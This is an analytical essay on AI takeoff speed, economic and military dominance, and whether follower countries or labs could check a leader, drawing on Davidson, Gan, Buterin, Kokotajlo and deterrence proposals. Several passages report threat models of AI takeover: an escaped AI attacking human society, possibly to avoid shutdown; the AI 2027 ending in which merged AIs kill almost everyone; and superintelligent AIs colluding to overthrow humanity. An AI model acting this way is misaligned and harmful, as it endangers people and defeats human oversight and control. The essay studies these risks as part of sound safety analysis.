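where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* × *Y*, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose two trading blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output and initially grow at 30% and 20% a year. The bigger bloc has 69% of the total after two years, 86% after three and 98% after 3.3. Output in the formula becomes infinite soon after that, so the formula can't hold once technology nears its limits. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

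Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone while other countries traded with each other, the other three quarters would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so they could try to outgrow the rest as a bloc.

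No country makes everything it needs, so leaving the world market would hurt the leader too. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still be the largest economy and could recover quickly if its output doubled at least once a year. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate trade terms that preserve its advantage.

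Davidson considers the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies with superhuman AI could earn a great deal by selling its help abroad. For example, their AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots could then build the next generation there. Buyers anywhere could also take American robots apart to copy them. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies were competing to make. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies extending today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

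The argument also needs a timescale before it can be applied to followers. Davidson estimates that soon after AI matches humans at all work, physical capital such as factories and robots could double in about a year. He also considers a company that has $1 trillion of capital, against the rest of the world's $400 trillion, and nine months before it loses its monopoly on the best AI. To catch up with the rest of the world in that time, it would need to double its capital every month. He at first thought such fast growth unlikely, but later found it more plausible if a software takeoff came first.

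The table also applies both doubling times to a country. It assumes that output rises in proportion to capital and that the rest of the world doesn't grow, which makes every figure favorable to the leader.

| Starting point | Share reached | Capital doubles yearly | Capital doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with 25% of world output | 50% | 1.6 years | 1.6 months |
| Country with 25% of world output | 90% | 4.8 years | 4.8 months |
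| Company with $1 trillion of capital | 50% | 8.6 years | 8.6 months |

In Gan's model, followers need roughly two to ten months to catch up once the leader's software stops improving. If capital doubles yearly, followers would have their own advanced AI long before the leader dominated the world economy, but if it doubles monthly, the leader could dominate first. Economic dominance is therefore a slow route to power unless robots and factories can copy themselves in about a month, which no industry has come close to doing.

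A leader might make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a leader that controlled the rest could stay ahead even after followers copied all its technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, especially if others anticipated the attempt.

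### How fast organizations adopt AI

All of these routes depend on organizations adopting AI, which they have so far done much more slowly than labs have improved it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports from Census Bureau data that 25.0% of American workplaces use AI and 28.2% are expected to be using it within six months. He describes the 28.2% as additional workplaces, but it is more likely the total, because he also compares actual use with what firms had predicted six months before. At that pace, half of American workplaces would be using AI in about four years.

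Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp) reports a Gallup survey from the second quarter of 2026, in which 52% of American employees used AI in their jobs and 47% said their organization had integrated it, up from 41% a quarter earlier. By August, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

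But most people who use AI don't use it for much of their work. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults in a May survey used generative AI for work, but that it took up only 6.3% of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of them. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort. Most organizations seem to have added AI to existing jobs without reorganizing the work around it.

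In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect this pattern to continue even as AI improves quickly. They argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI capabilities will. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. That lag would presumably apply to nuclear forces, which are about as safety-critical as any field.

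Kapoor and colleagues treat these delays as changeable. They want researchers to study how to speed up drug testing, for instance through computer simulation, and how regulators could change. If institutions can reform, *P* can shrink. A government that believed it was in a contest for survival would probably reform much faster than a hospital does in peacetime.

### Whether better AI could remove the delays

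Kapoor and colleagues say that many AI company leaders and some of the industry's strongest critics believe superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. This reply is worth taking seriously because the surveys measure how ordinary workplaces use AI that still needs people to direct it. Much of the delay comes from those people learning new tools and changing how they work together. AI that could do a whole job without supervision would require less of both.

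A leader could also gain a lot of power by converting just its own labs, a military command and a few large manufacturers, without waiting for the average workplace to adopt AI. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use it, well over twice the national share, and AI labs use it far more intensively than those firms do. The leader could also create new organizations staffed by AI instead of retraining old ones. Davidson describes how a small group that had seized power could use obedient AI to run a country's government and much of its economy.

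AI could shorten industrial delays in a similar way, by telling human workers how to get more from existing factories. Construction, tests on real equipment and the delivery of materials would still take time. Winter-Levy also told Rodriguez that even when technology changes overnight, states take longer to absorb it. Before attempting a first strike, a state would have to test its systems, revise its doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps with no room for error. AI could run many of those rehearsals in simulation, but it would have to guess how the opponent's hidden forces would respond.

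An AI acting on its own might skip steps that a government would insist on. Sotala argues that a fairly small edge in one offensive capability could give it a decisive advantage if attack in that field is easier than defense. But an AI that depends on power plants run by people would endanger itself by destroying their society before it could run and rebuild the plants itself, though it may attack anyway if it expects to be shut down. A reader of Sotala's essay points out that ordinary automation will gradually remove this dependence. Fast adoption of automation would therefore shorten the conversion time for an escaped AI as well as for its developer.

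### Who gains from slow conversion

Delays in converting better AI into power help a follower only if they slow the leader more. The follower also has to deploy AI in its companies, ministries and armed forces, and mobilization time already includes that work. If all organizations need an extra year to adopt AI, that year lengthens both *M* and *P*, and the follower is no closer to catching up in time.

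In the earlier example, the follower had a mobilization time (*M*) of 12 months, and *P* was 6 months. It got its sign 15 months into an 18-month takeoff, which left it 9 months to mobilize, 3 fewer than it needed. Suppose slow institutions add 6 months to both sides, raising *M* to 18 months and *P* to 12. The follower then needs 18 months and has 15, so it is still 3 months short. But if it can resist the leader with only the forces it already has, the delay doesn't increase *M*. It then needs 12 months and has 15, so it succeeds.

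Slow conversion therefore helps nuclear states most, because they can protect existing weapons with decoys and better communications while the leader has to build something new. Buterin also stressed defense in his reply to *AI 2027*. A follower with more factories than the leader may gain too, since it could copy the leader's software and build robots or drones faster. China could be in that position if it had enough chips to run the models.

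The leader has the advantage wherever the main delay is a shortage of chips. Because it can run more copies of its model, it can serve its armed forces, ministries and companies at once, while a follower has to choose among them. It can also learn sooner from its mistakes in deployment. Chips matter less when the delay comes from factories or people, because more AI planners can't make concrete set faster or persuade a general to trust an untested system.

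Firms, unlike states, compete for customers. A quarter of American workplaces use AI, so most of the market is still open, and a leading firm can't win it all in a few months if buyers take years to decide. That gives rivals time to offer something similar. But a leader could also use its AI to start its own businesses without waiting for customers to adopt it, and rivals would then have to compete with those businesses as well as with the model.

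## What each pairing of takeoff time and mobilization time implies

The longer the takeoff, the longer a follower can take to mobilize and still check the leader. Suppose the follower gets its sign to mobilize three months into the takeoff, and the leader needs six months after the takeoff to turn better AI into power. If the takeoff lasts 9 months, the follower's mobilization time, *M*, has to be under 9 + 6 − 3 = 12 months. The limit is 21 months for an 18-month takeoff and 63 months for a five-year one. The table uses these limits.

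| Mobilization time | Takeoff under 1 year | Takeoff of about 18 months | Takeoff of several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months: redirecting chips, copying a model | In time, but only with chips it already has. Optimism depends on large followers. | In time, on the same terms. The leader can redirect chips too. | In time, and useful as a stopgap while the follower builds. |
| 6 to 12 months: renting chips, or catching up with a leader that halts | Barely in time at best. Renting might add a fifth to a large lab's compute. Optimism is weak. | In time with 9 months or more to spare. Optimism is reasonable if owners will rent to followers. | In time. Optimism is strong. |
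| 1 to 3 years: new data centers | Too late. | In time only if the work takes under 21 months, with about a quarter of the leader's compute after 14. Optimism is doubtful. | In time, and the follower can build again. Optimism is strong if it keeps spending. |
| Over 3 years: new chip factories | Too late. | Too late. | In time only if the factories and everything after them take about five years or less. |

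*AI 2027* belongs in the left-hand column because its takeoff lasts roughly a year and turns a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Davidson and Houlden put about a 60% chance on a takeoff that fast. The AI Futures Project has since used 18 months as a worked example, but says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Naam's scepticism about the feedback loop and Christiano's older expectation of gradual change fit the right-hand column.

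Kapoor and colleagues reach an optimistic position for a different reason, which is that the slow institutions they describe lengthen *P*. If *P* were three years, even a 9-month takeoff would leave followers 42 months, enough time to build data centers twice, unless the same institutions slowed the followers just as much.

### One follower in three takeoffs

One example is a follower that is 6 months behind the leader, has 7% of the leader's compute, and needs 3 months to notice the takeoff and 14 months to build a data center. In Gan's model, a follower of this size closes about 8% of the capability gap each month by copying.

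In month 3, the follower orders a new site with as much compute as the leader has that day. The site opens in month 17. With compute doubling every six months, the leader has five times as much by then, so the new site raises the follower's share from 7% to only 27%. The table assumes the follower keeps that share from then on. The gaps use Gan's scale, on which the whole takeoff covers a distance of 1.

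| Length of takeoff | When the new site opens | Capability gap when the leader finishes | When the follower reaches the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 8 months after the leader finishes | 0.81 | 7 months after the leader |
| 18 months | 1 month before | 0.64 | 5 months after |
| 60 months | 43 months before | 0.42 | 4 months after |

In the 9-month takeoff, the new data center contributes nothing because the follower reaches the top of the scale about a month before it opens. The follower gets there by copying and by using its own improving AI. In the 18-month takeoff, the data center shortens the follower's delay from seven and a half months to five.

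If the leader needs six months to turn its AI into power, the follower is a month late in the fastest takeoff and a month or two early in the others. If the leader needs only a few weeks, using cyber operations, the follower is late in all three takeoffs. The leader would also keep improving beyond the end of the scale, so a follower that reached this level would still be behind.

The five-year takeoff helps the follower surprisingly little, because most of the acceleration comes in the last year and the follower still has only 27% of the leader's compute. But the extra time does give the follower a chance to build a second site. If that site, ordered in month 17, made the follower's compute equal to the leader's by month 31, and the follower then kept pace, it would finish about two days behind. The follower would need 36 times as much compute as the leader had at the start, so only a very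 rich firm or a large state could do this.

The next table changes one input at a time in the 18-month takeoff.

| Change to the follower | Capability gap when the leader finishes | Months until the follower reaches the same level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 5 |
| Starts 3 months behind, not 6 | 0.63 | 4.8 |
| Notices immediately | 0.60 | 4.6 |
| Builds in 7 months, not 14 | 0.49 | 2.8 |
| Copies twice as fast | 0.48 | 3 |
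| Starts with half of the leader's compute | 0.41 | 2 |
| Copies nothing | 0.95 | 13 |

Copying matters most, compute second, and the initial lag least, though the lag is what people usually quote when they discuss who is ahead. A small follower that starts three months closer loses most of that advantage within a year because it can't keep up with the leader's research.

Early warning also helps little here, but only because the follower's response is weak. With three extra months of notice, the follower can bring its site online sooner, but even with that site it has only 27% of the leader's compute. A follower that could reach parity would gain much more from the same warning.

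### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs make a deal and merge into a single system called Consensus-1. It covers the land with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with a dozen biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepts the timeline for the sake of argument but objects that the leader's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are, even though the same scenario has cures for cancer and aging by 2029.

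Buterin suggests that in the biological attack, better air filtering might cut the transmission of airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection of infection threefold, and modest improvements to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. If the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

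He makes a similar case for computer security. If only attackers had a superintelligent bug finder, they would find many flaws, but developers who had one too could remove the flaws before releasing their software. He also wants people to have their own AI to analyze what they are told, as a defense against persuasion. Even without winning outright, defenders might deter an AI that already held a powerful position if its attack had a high chance of partly failing.

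If he is right, a follower can check the leader without matching it, and mobilization takes less time than the table suggests. But he sets three conditions: local authorities outside the leading AI's control run physical security, the AI can't disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that anyone would be left to meet these conditions. He expects the leading companies to absorb their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business during 2028. The leader's AI would then control the development of defensive technology, and it could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. He also thinks a six-month lead is probably too big for a rival to defend against, partly because the stronger AI could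 find a strategy the weaker one had not considered.

He thinks hardened networks might prevent a sudden defeat, but a country like France would still have to beat an army of robots built by the two largest economies. He concedes that events would probably be messier than the scenario, that slower timelines leave more room for defense, and that blanket hostility to open-source AI is riskier if Buterin is right.

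Tom Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month delay seems fine if an AI needs years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. That is a good answer if the takeover relies on robot armies, but a poor one if it relies on hacking or political influence, which require the leader to build little. If a second strong AI exists and remains independent, Buterin is right that the scenario treats defenders unfairly. The real disagreement is about whether there would be such an AI, and Buterin himself writes that defense is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead.

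### When several leaders are already level

The table assumes that followers have to scale up, but several American labs already have research staff, frontier models and plenty of compute, so their mobilization time is close to zero. Kokotajlo says he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even during an intelligence explosion.

Gan's equations suggest that such a group could stay close in capability. In an 18-month takeoff, a lab that has as much compute as the leader but starts three months behind finishes one month behind, with a capability gap of 0.25, even if it copies nothing. If it starts one month behind, it finishes about ten days behind, with a gap of 0.11. But in a 9-month takeoff, the lab that starts three months behind finishes seven weeks behind, with a gap of about 0.5.

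This is the best case for optimism about a balance of power in a fast takeoff, but it depends on the labs staying separate. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the United States slows down, the American projects merge. A government that feared China could order a merger to pool chips, which would remove the domestic check. Davidson takes Buterin's argument as a reason to oppose putting all development into one project.

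American labs nearly level with the leader also wouldn't protect everyone. They could stop one company from dominating American customers or the American government. But they all answer to that government, so they offer little protection to China, or to a smaller ally that the United States decides to cut off. For those countries, the follower that matters is still outside the United States and still has to mobilize.

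### Checks that don't require catching up

A country that can't match the leader may still be able to slow it down. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Davidson advises countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan not to build their own frontier AI, because he thinks catching up would be very hard. He wants them to trade chips, chip-making equipment, data center sites and diplomatic support for guaranteed access to American models. If the United States refused, they could threaten to sell to China instead.

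An embargo works slowly because it doesn't affect chips the leader already has. If the leader's compute stopped growing on the first day of Gan's 18-month takeoff, the takeoff would last about 32 months. But a chip takes eight or nine months to go from wafer to use, so if an embargo starting that day stopped only new production, chips already being made would still arrive and the takeoff would last only about 21 months. If compute stopped growing in month 12, the takeoff would lengthen by little more than a month. An embargo on chip-making equipment would take even longer to have an effect.

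The threat is therefore most valuable before the takeoff. Davidson also suggests that allies demand kill switches on American data centers while they still have leverage, so they could destroy the computers if the United States broke its promise of access. As a last safeguard, he wants them to insist that superintelligent AI be designed to refuse to crush other countries. He admits that the United States would have to permanently give up political and military power to AI to make this binding, which it might consider insane. One commenter worried that encouraging allies to play the two powers against each other would lead to chaos.

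Rivals could apply a harsher check by threatening sabotage, a deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The attacks could start covertly and escalate to targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger would be a large number of AIs doing fully autonomous AI research.

For a saboteur, *M* is only the time it needs to prepare and launch an attack, which could be weeks if its agencies have planned ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect intelligence agencies to do this planning because they already spy on rivals' technology. They respond to the objection that a takeoff could take days or weeks by saying that most projections range from months to years. So saboteurs would usually have time to act if they knew the takeoff had begun.

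Detecting a rival's progress may be harder than responding to it. Jason Ross Arnold, whose objection Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, warns that states can't observe rivals' AI well and that sudden advances could catch them off guard. The title of the AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* names this difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that automation increases smoothly, so a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. METR's wide range for Anthropic's acceleration also suggests that progress is hard to observe, since a foreign spy service would probably know less than METR did.

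Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to agree on inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat is supposed to get states to accept inspections, yet without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat.

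MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Under the square-root rule, a leader that lost 11% of its chips would do research at 94% of its former speed. If an attack destroyed half of the leader's compute in month 12 of Gan's takeoff and growth then resumed, the leader would finish only two months late. Attackers would have to strike repeatedly or do far more damage.

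A short delay can still greatly help a follower that is nearly level with the leader, and sabotage may deter a leader by making its investment less certain. But critics at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack. Wildeford also rejects the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could get decisively ahead. If they are right, followers have less need for sabotage.

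MIRI would move the trigger earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals can see both, and they would have a year or more to respond. But states would have to threaten each other over ordinary-looking construction and give up some benefits of AI.

States could also agree in advance to slow down. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule that would let companies use an AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would lengthen *T*. It would probably also shorten *U*, since the public would usually get a model before its developer could use it for research. The group thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Its *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from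 2030 to 2040, long enough for followers to build new chip factories.

If such a deal collapsed, followers could be worse off than before, because chips would have kept accumulating while research was paused. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the race would be much faster and more dangerous than without the deal. In Gan's model, compute grows 16-fold during a two-year pause, which shortens a subsequent takeoff from 18 months to about six and a half months. *AI 2040* proposes mutually assured compute destruction as a remedy, so that neither side could use its accumulated chips to race.

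### Why rivals who arrive in time may not make anyone safer

Competition can shorten the takeoff that followers are trying to match. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. A lab that speeds up improves its own chance of winning, while most of the added danger falls on the others. A one-year head start over two equally matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%.

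| Who decides the pace | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| One rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

The percentages are not forecasts, because Gan chose the strength of competition so that three labs would produce an 18-month takeoff and took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The direction of the effect matters more than the exact percentages. A new rival could check the leader, but it also gives every lab a reason to hurry, which leaves slower followers less time.

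In Gan's model, this pressure disappears if every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, because none can get ahead and each chooses the same slow pace as under a common rule. This supports Buterin's case for spreading technology widely, although real labs publish late and keep a lot private. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

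A leader's caution can also raise the total risk if it lets a foreign follower catch up. In Gan's model of two countries, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both race. If the leader instead slows down whenever its monthly risk gets too high, the danger from its own AI falls, but the combined chance of a catastrophe rises to 97%. This is because the leader slows most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and a less careful follower catches up.

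*Against racing to AGI* adds that a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to start a war before that happens. A follower that is catching up may no longer have that reason, but its progress may give the leader the same one.

The follower's own AI may also be unsafe. Kokotajlo expects that making AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, so careful companies would fall outside the group he thinks could balance the leader. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden argued that several superintelligent AIs with goals of their own might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. They would need only a way to communicate and something to gain, even if they had no shared origin.

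Davidson thought people might break up such a conspiracy by offering a reward to an AI that reported the others. People could make credible promises through courts and contracts, while AIs planning a coup would have little reason to trust one another. Finnveden favored trying such offers but thought it less than 50% likely that people would make a large enough one, even if it would save them. He also doubted that people could judge which AI was telling the truth once all the AIs were far more intelligent than any human. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, and that people might well fail to make them.
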